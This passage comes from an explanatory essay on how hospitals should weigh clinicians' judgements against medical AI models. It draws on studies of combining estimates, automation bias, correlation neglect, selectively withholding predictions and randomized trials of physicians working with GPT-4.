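A hospital could test the four grounds separately if clinicians recorded which one they relied on for each override. If overrides based on new evidence were right 70% of the time and those based on suspected bias 40%, the hospital could allow overrides for new evidence and discourage those for suspected bias. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the conditions for deference easily, but he thinks narrow imaging tools come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation.

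### Whether a clinician and a model can be peers

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes two arguments for deferring to an AI system. Bjerring and Busch (2021) take the system to be superior and conclude that a practitioner, as a seeker of truth, has a duty to align her verdict with it. They are uneasy about this conclusion because they think it conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion and are similarly confident. They find it hard to say how much weight the algorithm deserves when nobody can see how it reached its answer, but they think deferring would be reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

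That reason is weaker than it looks. Several experts together are usually more accurate than one, but an algorithm trained on their opinions may copy them imperfectly. If researchers also use those opinions as the reference answer, they will score the algorithm as correct when it repeats mistakes that the experts share.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* gives reasons to doubt that anyone can settle whether a clinician and an AI system are peers. Philosophers define peers partly by qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias. It is difficult to judge whether two people are equal in these qualities, and the terms hardly apply to an AI system. This is a good objection to basing a strategy on peerhood in the philosophers' sense, but a weaker objection to ranking the two by accuracy, because a hospital can count correct answers without deciding whether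 a model is intelligent.

Counting correct answers can't measure or rank the accuracy of strategies when a decision has no reference answer, though, and the same work describes a case that may not have one. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, recommends close monitoring without treatment. Guidelines don't establish which is better for such patients, so nobody can mark either recommendation as correct, and both could be partly right. A hospital might compare deaths, clots and bleeds instead, but it would see only what happened under the treatment each patient received.

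Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that a second physician decide whenever the AI system disagrees with the physician in charge. A hospital can apply this rule without knowing whether the system or the physician in charge is more accurate, but without that knowledge it can't tell whether the rule is worth applying. In the 1,000-patient example, the second physician would have to be right in more than 63% of the 190 disagreement cases for the rule to be more accurate than following the model. The first physician was right in only 37% of them, so a colleague with similar training and blind spots might well fall short.

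### The same rank with different results

Ranking the model and the clinician by accuracy doesn't show how much their errors overlap, which is the simplest reason not to choose by rank alone. In each row below, the model is right for 850 of 1,000 patients and the clinician for 800. As before, the clinician rejects 60% of the model's correctable errors and 20% of the answers that only the model gets right.

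| Patients for whom both are wrong | Only the model right | Only the clinician right | Following the model | Skilled overriding | Perfect arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent errors) | 170 | 120 | 850 | 888 | 970 |
| 80 (the earlier example) | 120 | 70 | 850 | 868 | 920 |
| 150 (clinician wrong whenever the model is) | 50 | 0 | 850 | 840 | 850 |

The model is more accurate than the clinician in all three rows, but letting the clinician override it adds 38 correct decisions in the top row, adds 18 in the middle row and loses 10 in the bottom row. A hospital that always followed the more accurate of the two would be right to do so only in the bottom row. A less accurate clinician can therefore improve on the model if she is right about some of the patients it gets wrong and can tell which patients those are.

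Rank comes closest to settling the choice when one source is nearly perfect, since the other then has few errors to correct.

### Accuracy ratio, overlap and the chance of picking the better source

Soll and Larrick (2009) proposed a model of when a person should average their own estimate with a piece of advice and when they should choose one of the two. As Bednarik and Schultze (2015) explain in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, the model uses three quantities: the probability that the person correctly identifies the better source, the ratio of the two sources' accuracy, and how much of their information is redundant. Averaging is usually more accurate, but choosing is better when the difference in accuracy is large and easy to see. A systematic bias shared by both sources further favors choosing, since averaging can't remove an error that both make.

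Suppose that a model's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and a clinician's by 20, and that their errors are uncorrelated. An equal average of the two is typically off by 11.2 points. Always choosing the model would be better, but by squared error, choosing between the two beats averaging only if the person picks the model more than about 92% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 13.2 points and the threshold falls to 75%. If the clinician is off by 15 points instead of 20 and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging is more accurate than always choosing the model.

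Soll and Larrick compared only averaging and choosing. In their experiments, people chose one estimate in nearly half of cases and averaged in about a fifth, so in the rest they probably weighted the two unequally. Bednarik and Schultze therefore added a third strategy, which weights the estimates based on how accurate the person believes each source to be. If the errors are independent and the person knows the accuracy ratio exactly, this strategy is at least as good as averaging or choosing. The table applies their formulas to the clinician who is typically off by 15 points and the model that is typically off by 10. In the last column, she overestimates her own accuracy relative to the model's by a factor of three, measured in squared errors.

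| Rule | Typical error if she judges the ratio correctly | Typical error if she overestimates herself |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the source she thinks better | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Weight each source by its believed accuracy | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Equal average | 9.0 | 9.0 |

If she gets the rank wrong, she loses 5 points by choosing one source, 1.3 by weighting them and nothing by averaging. Following and ignoring the model therefore depend most on getting the rank right, because each bases every decision on one source. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that a person who can only average or choose should average unless one source's squared error seems to be at least three times the other's, which matches the earlier condition for uncorrelated errors. Their analysis assumes independent errors without systematic bias, so it probably makes combining look somewhat better than it would be in a clinic.

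Evidence from diagnosis supports the same conclusion. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues of more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. They pooled doctors' answers by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's answer. Pooling was more accurate than the best doctor in a group only when the members were about equally accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, the best doctor alone was more accurate than the group.

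This finding supports the rank-first view. Both pooling rules treat all doctors alike, so a hospital needs some idea of their accuracy before it can use either rule safely. The finding doesn't extend to formulas with fitted weights, which can give a weaker source a small influence. With only one clinician and one model, majority voting is impossible without a third opinion, which leaves the most-confident rule. That rule makes sense only if a clinician's "very sure" means about the same as a model's 95%.

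### The "no free lunch" theorem

A hospital that has just bought a model may have no patients for whom it has the clinician's judgement, the model's judgement and a known outcome. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that almost no rule for combining the two judgements is safe enough to use without data from such patients.

They make four assumptions:

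1. The clinician and the model each give calibrated probabilities.
2. The decision is yes or no, and all errors are equally bad. Each source alone therefore says yes above 50%.
3. The strategy is a fixed rule *C*(*h*, *m*) that turns the two probabilities into a decision. It uses nothing else and involves no chance.
4. Nothing is known about how the two sets of probabilities and the outcomes go together. The errors may be independent or may overlap in any way.

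Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate of the two sources, whatever the patients are like. This is a weak requirement, because a rule can meet it without improving on either source. They prove that every reliable rule always adopts the decision of the same source, except when the other source is completely certain. Averaging is therefore not reliable, and neither is trusting whichever source is more confident.

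The proof builds a population in which a given rule fails. Here is one for the equal average, made by the same method:

| Patients | Clinician | Model | Have the disease | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 20% | All | 47.5% |
| 10 | 75% | 0% | None | 37.5% |
| 120 | 0% | 20% | None | 10% |
| 30 | 20% | 75% | All | 47.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 75% | None | 37.5% |
| 120 | 20% | 0% | None | 10% |

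Both sources are calibrated. The clinician gives a 75% probability of disease to 40 patients, of whom 30 have it, and a 20% probability to 150 patients, of whom 30 have it. The same is true of the model. Each alone is wrong about 40 of the 320 patients, so they are equally accurate. Averaging their probabilities equally gives a "no" for every patient and misses all 60 people with the disease. Trusting the more confident source gives the same result, since 20% is further from 50% than 75% is. In this population, averaging therefore gives worse decisions than using either source alone.

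Calibration describes each source separately. If the clinician is calibrated, 75% of the patients to whom the clinician gives a 75% probability have the disease, but that doesn't determine how common the disease is among those to whom the model gives 20%. Finding that out requires data on patients with both judgements and a known outcome. Here, the data would show that every patient given 75% by one source and 20% by the other has the disease. Answering yes whenever both probabilities are at least 10% would then be right for all 320 patients.

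Under the theorem's assumptions, a hospital can know exactly how the clinician and the model rank in accuracy and still have no safe way to combine them. If a source is calibrated, its expected accuracy is the average of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, over its own probabilities. Anyone could therefore calculate from the estimates alone that the clinician and the model are each right 87.5% of the time.

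The theorem allows one kind of collaboration, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides them only when it is certain of an obvious mistake, such as a prediction that a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema. This is safe if the overriding party is calibrated, because a calibrated source is always right when it is certain. A probability of 95% is not enough, since it may be far from correct for the patients on whom the two sources disagree. Clinicians are sometimes certain and wrong, so even this exception needs checking in practice.

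The theorem is less discouraging than its name suggests, because it shows only that a rule can fail for some population, and my invented population is an unusual one. In the earlier studies of seriously ill patients and of intensive care, formulas that combined physicians' estimates with a model's did better than either alone. The theorem also concerns decisions rather than probabilities. Peng and colleagues note that for squared error, averaging can never do worse than the worse source. In the table above, the average has a better Brier score (0.068) than either source alone (0.098), but it makes 50% more errors and misses every case. A hospital that picked its strategy by Brier score would still choose the average.

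In other settings, collaboration reportedly works when the sources make independent errors and there are data on how they behave together. A hospital can't guarantee that a clinician and a model err independently, because both may make mistakes on the same scans, so it has to rely on the data. Fitted mixes and trained routers both use such data, but a clinician who only sees a percentage on a screen usually doesn't have them.

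### Estimating rank without outcomes

It is sometimes possible to estimate who is more accurate without any outcomes. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, do so from how often people agree with others. If two people make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, and are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they agree with probability

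*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

A more accurate person agrees with others more often, as long as those others are right more than half of the time. The correlation between average agreement and accuracy was 0.56 among 101 radiologists reading 155 mammograms, and 0.83 among 40 dermatologists judging 108 skin lesions. Poor readers made many different errors, so their judgments were less alike than those of good readers.

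The method needs at least three judges, because one clinician and one model always agree with each other equally often and so can't be ranked. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and two clinicians are right 80% and 75% of the time. If all errors are independent, the model agrees with the other two 69% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the better clinician and 66% for the weaker one, so the method ranks all three correctly. But if the clinicians trained together and agree with each other 80% of the time instead of 65%, their averages rise to about 76% and 74%, and the model ranks last even though it is the most accurate.

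Kurvers and colleagues found that moderate correlation between people's errors weakens the method but does not usually make it fail. They warn, however, that it can fail when some subgroups are more alike than others, and clinicians and a model are such subgroups. Agreement is therefore a poor way to decide whether clinicians are more accurate than a model, although it is a reasonable way to compare clinicians with one another.

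### Experiments in which people had the last word

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The result varied with which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations, though still much better than people alone.

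One of the pooled studies shows the contrast using the same design for two tasks. Participants saw a case and an AI prediction, then decided. The AI was 73% accurate at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the percentages alone can't confirm it. If people's errors were independent of the AI's in both tasks, no single pair of override rates could produce both results, so people must have been more discerning about birds. But if people and the AI tended to be wrong about the same reviews and rarely about the same birds, people could have been equally discerning in both tasks.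 Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on each individual case.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore apply to weighing the output as advice, and provide almost no evidence about combining the two judgments by a formula or routing cases between person and AI. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI beforehand. Their average gain over the better of the two was 0.22 (95% interval −0.42 to 0.87), which is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate loss.

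The experiments are old, and their results varied widely between studies. As models improve, the AI alone will presumably be better in more clinics. The 2026 study of Google's mammography tool as a second reader fits the pattern, as human arbitration removed most of the sensitivity the tool had added. Knowing which is more accurate is therefore useful as a warning, because a hospital whose model is clearly more accurate than its clinicians should not assume that showing them the output is the best way to use it.

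### Whose rank counts

Such comparisons usually average the results of many clinicians, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two doctors differ only in how they weigh a missed case against a false alarm. The more cautious one detects 91% of cases of a disease and raises false alarms for 50% of healthy patients, while the other detects 38% and raises false alarms for 5%. Suppose also that a model can match either doctor exactly, depending on the threshold the hospital sets. On average, the doctors detect 65% of cases, with false alarms for 27.5% of healthy patients. At that false alarm rate, the model could detect about 77% of cases. It would seem to beat the doctors by 12 percentage points, although it is no better than either of them.

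Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, use this problem to argue for comparing the model with one doctor at a time. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw the model's ROC curve.
2. Estimate each doctor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, along with the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of patients.
3. If the doctor's point lies below the curve with enough certainty, replace that doctor's diagnoses with the model's. The threshold should be one at which the model does at least as well on both measures. Otherwise, keep the doctor.
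4. Check the resulting mixture of doctors and model on cases that played no part in the first three steps.

They applied it to a Chinese programme of free health checks for couples planning a pregnancy, in which doctors judged the risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false-alarm rate averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Some doctors called almost every case high-risk, and others almost none. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, likewise found that professionals differ both in how readily they say yes and in how accurate they are.

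At a 95% level of certainty, the model outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. The proportion was 51.2% among doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% among those who had worked only in county hospitals. Replacing the outperformed doctors raised overall sensitivity by 46.6% and lowered the false-alarm rate by 10.1%. The model was weak, with an area under the curve just above 0.68, so the result reflects how hard the task was for the doctors as much as the strength of the model.

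Some of the other 53.9% of doctors were probably kept because there was too little data to show that they were worse than the model. The typical doctor had about 400 diagnoses on record. If 5% of those pregnancies had ended badly, a doctor's sensitivity would be estimated from about 20 cases, and an estimate of 50% could easily be off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

The test also assumes that each doctor applies one threshold to all patients. A doctor who is quicker to warn couples for whom a missed risk would be especially serious can fall below the curve without being less skilled, and the test might then lead to a doctor being replaced whose decisions were sensible. The recorded outcomes may also be misleading. If a correct warning leads a couple to get treatment that prevents an abnormal birth, the warning would be recorded as a false alarm.

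The test's main limitation is that it gives each doctor only two options, to follow the model or to ignore it. A doctor below the curve may still have information that the model lacks, and a regression could use that doctor's judgement as an input. Feng and colleagues tried a version that decided between doctor and model case by case, but it did no better on their data.

Even for one clinician, whether the model or the clinician is more accurate can vary with the kind of patient. In the earlier routing example, the model was more accurate overall, but the clinician was right more often about patients with scars. The ranking can also change with the decision threshold and with the share of patients who are ill, as it did when half of the invented patients had the disease. A statement such as "the model is better than the clinician" is therefore incomplete without the clinician, patients and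 threshold it applies to.

### What would settle the matter

A hospital can test the rank-first view like any other strategy. It splits its records into two parts and uses the first to estimate whether the model is more accurate than the clinician, about as accurate or less accurate. Under the rank-first view, the hospital would then follow the model, average the two predictions or ignore the model, respectively. The hospital also picks the strategy that scored best on the first part, regardless of rank. It then uses the second part to compare how accurate the decisions are under each choice.

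Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, used this kind of design for groups of three people reading images of the lower back. On a random 70% of the images, they identified the best reader in each group and measured how similar the three were in accuracy. They then compared the best reader with the group's majority vote on the other 30%, and repeated the split 500 times for each group. A comparison of clinicians and a model needs the same precaution, because a hospital can only estimate from its past patients which of the two is more accurate.

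The better choice will probably depend on how much data there is. In the 1,000-patient example, by the earlier sample-size formula, it takes about 590 patients to establish that the model is more accurate than the clinician, and about 1,600 to establish that skilled overriding is more accurate than following the model. A small hospital with a few hundred records might therefore learn which of the two is more accurate but not which strategy is best, and choosing by rank would be a sensible stopgap. With several thousand records, it would have little reason not to compare the strategies as well. When the rank is too close to call, it hardly matters for choosing between following the model and ignoring it, since the two strategies are then almost equally accurate. The hospital would do better to measure how far the model's errors overlap with the clinician's.

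One hospital's result would not settle the general question, because the extent to which clinicians and models make the same errors differs between tasks. Settling it would require repeating the test on many sets of records, with different specialties, clinicians and current models, including some sets in which the model is far more accurate than the clinicians.

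## Whether clinicians can tell when the model is wrong

When clinicians weigh a model's output as advice, their decisions are more accurate than the model's only if they override its errors much more readily than its correct answers. In the example of 1,000 patients, they had to be 1.71 times as likely to override the model when it was wrong as when it was right. It is not enough for clinicians to have information that the model lacks, as the physicians who assessed bleeding patients did.

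### Measuring it in a reader study

A reader study can measure this skill if each clinician records an unaided judgement and then an assisted judgement of the same case. The analyst uses the cases where the unaided judgement and the model disagreed. Among cases where only the clinician was right, *t* is the share of assisted judgements that are still right. Among cases where only the model was right, *f* is the share that are still wrong. The analyst then compares *t*/*f* with the break-even ratio.

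The four invented patients from the earlier data table give an example, with treatment starting at a risk of 20%. Only the doctor was right at first about patients 2 and 3. Dr A stayed at 30% for patient 2, but Dr B moved from 5% to 25% for patient 3 and would now treat a healthy person, so *t* is ½. Only the model was right at first about patients 1 and 4, and both doctors switched to its answer, so *f* is 0. The doctors moved 50% and 75% of the way towards the model's output when it was right, and 0% and 44% of the way when it was wrong.

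Clinicians may change an answer just because they look at the case again, so a careful study also has them read some cases twice without the model. A bigger problem is that good models rarely make errors that a clinician would have avoided. If the clinician is right and the model is wrong in 7% of 300 cases, only 21 cases can be used to measure *t*, and an observed value of 60% could easily reflect a true value of 40% or 80%. Researchers often include extra wrong advice to get more of these cases.

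### Physicians given wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

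Labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it just as much. Asking clinicians what they think of a tool may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will use it.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues call those who rejected neither "susceptible".

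Two cases are too few to identify a susceptible person, however. The published shares imply that radiologists rejected wrong advice about half the time. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting it, about a quarter would reject both pieces of wrong advice and a quarter would reject neither, which is close to what happened. Assuming an equal chance for everyone also comes close to the results for the other physicians, who rejected wrong advice about 38% of the time. None of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted susceptibility, as we would expect if most of the variation were luck.

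The results can also be compared with always following the advice, which would have been right in 75% of cases. The table's figures are calculated from the published ones.

| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Ratio | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50% | 10% | 5.3 | 80% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 38% | 25% | 1.5 | 66% |

The advice included six correct suggestions for every two wrong ones, so the break-even ratio is 3. The radiologists had a higher ratio and were more accurate than the advice, while the other physicians had a lower ratio and did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. These ratios cover all cases, not only disagreements, because the participants gave no unaided judgements to compare with the advice.

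The scoring probably overstates both groups' accuracy, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis was counted as correct even if the replacement was also wrong. Without unaided judgements, we also can't tell how many mistakes the advice caused, since some physicians would have made the same mistakes alone. Two of the cases in which accuracy depended heavily on the advice involved well-known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart. Still, physicians were more confident in their correct diagnoses, so they had some sense of when they might be mistaken.

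### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

Gaube and colleagues chose the errors in the advice they showed participants, whereas Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used output from a real system, CheXpert. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they analysed the experiments behind the Collab-CXR data set, in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without that output, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

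CheXpert had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its output with the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88, so those judgements contained useful information that CheXpert's output did not.

When radiologists saw the AI's output, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Yet on average their probabilities came no closer to the reference answer. Seeing the clinical history did bring them closer, by about 4%.

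The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when its output was in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that the finding was absent. The differences by radiologists' confidence may partly be an artefact, because a radiologist who gives an extreme answer once will tend to give a less extreme one on a second reading, with or without AI. This problem doesn't affect the differences by the AI's confidence.

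To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log-odds after seeing the output = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more common such an output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. An ideal radiologist has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the AI evidence that her own reading did not already include. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Giving it too much weight, with *b* larger than *d*, is automation bias.

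In the best-fitting version, *d* was close to 1 and *b* was smaller, which means the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

The two mistakes can partly offset each other. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20% (odds of 0.25), and the AI's output is three times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. If the output were all new evidence, the odds would rise to 0.75 and the probability to 43%. But suppose the AI is mostly responding to a shadow she has already taken into account, and among patients with that shadow, the output is only 1.2 times as common in those with the finding as in those without it. The correct probability is then 23%.

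A radiologist who treats the evidence as new but gives it half weight multiplies her odds by √3, or about 1.7, and arrives at a probability of 30%. If the threshold for follow-up is 25%, she orders a test that the evidence doesn't justify, even though she has underweighted the AI. If the AI had detected something she had missed, the correct probability would have been 43%, and her 30% would have been too low.

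Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a radiologist's only error is giving the AI's prediction too little weight, her decisions are never worse than if she had ignored it. She moves in the right direction but not far enough, so the evidence supports any change she makes to a decision. If she treats evidence she shares with the AI as new, however, she can make changes that the evidence doesn't support. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help in some cases and do harm in others.

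They conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its output. This argument for routing is based on how people use advice rather than on how accurate they are without it.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the results. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Before starting, the radiologists had also studied fifty examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension test. But Collab-CXR has no confirmed diagnoses, so "more accurate" here means closer to the specialists' pooled opinion.

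### Counting the same evidence twice

The second mistake is a form of correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how much independence can matter. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A clinician and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. A flag from either one alone means the person has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If their evidence is independent, a flag from both raises this to 83%.

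Now suppose the AI flags exactly the same people as the clinician because it relies on the same signs. Its flag then adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A clinician who neglects the correlation would think it was 83%.

Amin and colleagues use a simple model to work out when this mistake makes advice harmful. The clinician and the AI each estimate a quantity, such as a patient's level of risk, from a set of clues. Each source's precision is the inverse of the variance of its error, so more clues mean higher precision. Let *H* be the clinician's precision, *M* the AI's, and *P* the precision of what everyone knows before seeing the patient. Let *s* be the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has, and let *T* = *P* + *H* + *M*. The average squared errors are then

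clinician alone: 1/(*P* + *H*)

AI alone: 1/(*P* + *M*)

clinician who sees the AI's output and treats it as independent: 1/*T* + 2*sM*/*T*²

The last term is the cost of the shared clues. If the clinician already has less than half of the AI's clues, seeing the output always improves on her unaided judgement, despite her mistake. If she has more than half of them, it helps only when

*M* > (2*s* − 1)(*P* + *H*)

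A weak AI system that mostly repeats what the clinician knows therefore makes her less accurate. The table shows her average squared error with *P* and *H* both set to 1, which makes her error 0.50 without the AI.

| Share of the AI's clues that she already has | Weaker AI (*M* = ½), ideal use | Weaker AI, treated as independent | Equally good AI (*M* = 1), ideal use | Equally good AI, treated as independent |
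|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Three-quarters | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

In the bottom row, even ideal use of the output hardly reduces her error, so a hospital would lose very little by hiding it from her. In the top row, her assumption of independence is correct, so it doesn't add to her error.

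The problem is different with a much better AI system, which can help a clinician but still make better decisions without her. Suppose that *M* is 2 and the AI has all of the clinician's clues plus an equal number of others. Seeing its output lowers the clinician's error from 0.50 to 0.375, so she would correctly feel that it had helped her. But the AI's error alone is 0.33. Her error is higher because she counts her own clues twice, once directly and once through the AI.

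Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, but their model doesn't quite support that. In the model, the clues the AI can obtain limit its precision, and that limit may be too low for the AI alone to beat an assisted clinician. If the important clues come from examining the patient and nobody records them, better AI won't remove the clinician's advantage. The model also assumes that clinicians know exactly how accurate they and the AI are, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments gave the AI too little weight. That would reduce both the harm from double counting and the benefit from new evidence.

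They suggest training AI systems to predict what clinicians miss instead of what clinicians already see. Clinicians who treated the output as new evidence would then be closer to the truth.

### Hiding the predictions that are wrong

If clinicians can't recognise the model's errors, a hospital might try hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 clinicians, most of them in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. The clinicians decided whether to treat each condition.

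Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw the AI system's scores for all three conditions. For the others, the system withheld certain scores and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the reference diagnoses. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, 28 of the 135 in total. No hospital could do this, because it would have to know the diagnoses already. A real system would have to withhold predictions that seemed uncertain, so it would withhold more correct ones and miss some confident errors. The trial therefore shows how clinicians react when a system withholds all of its errors and little else.

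The table covers only the predictions in the withheld group.

| | Treatment decisions right | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. Clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily, so clinicians gave less thought to the others.

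A missed treatment may be worse than an unnecessary one for these patients, so a hospital could prefer unaided clinicians to this design. Clinicians' experience with such tools may also matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used one in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so we can't be confident that experience caused the difference.

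The first two rows also give a rough estimate of *t*. If nobody who was already wrong became right after seeing wrong advice, clinicians kept about 50 of every 62 correct judgements, or 81%. Berger and colleagues found a similar figure, 80%, for people who received an AI's answer as advice. But those people also rejected the AI's correct answers 66% of the time, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. A high *t* can therefore come from stubbornness as well as skill, and we can't tell which it was here because the table leaves out nearly all of the correct predictions.

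### Two trials with the same cases

Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial became a standard example of physicians failing to benefit from an AI system that outperformed them. On a set of written cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians with only conventional resources, such as search engines and reference works, had a median of 74%. Giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores. The researchers suggested that the physicians lacked skill in prompting it.

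Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and the scoring scheme with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The system then showed where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and invited the physician to discuss the case. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, and others had to answer before seeing it.

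| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second, after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's median score was 89.5%, similar to the 92% in the earlier trial, so a better underlying model probably doesn't explain the improvement. Neither AI-assisted group differed significantly from the AI alone, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good, because the AI's score is based on only 30 answers, five for each of six cases. The graders may also have slightly underrated the AI, because it suggested seven next steps without ranking them and they counted only the first three.

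Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, which is plausible, but the two trials also differed in other ways. About a third of the physicians in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. The new workflow also required everyone to paste the whole case into the system, so nobody could miss its full analysis by asking a narrow question. To show what the synthesis and critiques added, a trial would need a third group that pasted the whole case into ordinary GPT-4.

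Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. This shows that the advice helped. It doesn't show that the physicians could spot its errors, because someone who switched at random to a more accurate model's answers would also gain more correct answers than they lost, as in the 1,000-patient example. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the case again.

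Physicians clearly caught at least one of the AI's errors. The AI described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever. A physician pointed out that the case description didn't mention a fever, and the AI corrected itself. This error was easy to check because the case description gave the temperature. Clinicians have much less to check when the AI misjudges which of two diseases is more likely.

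### Who answers first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, while one who has already written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon that diagnosis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall, but the 95% interval ran from about −2 to 8, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

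AI systems can also anchor on a physician's answer. As described earlier, this one repeated the physician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. Its suggested next steps also included all of the physician's in 52% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. The AI-second group therefore received advice that was less independent than it looked. This makes correlation neglect more harmful, because a physician may take a matching answer as confirmation when the AI has partly copied it from the physician. Software could prevent this by sending the case to the AI without the physician's answer and adding that answer only for the synthesis.

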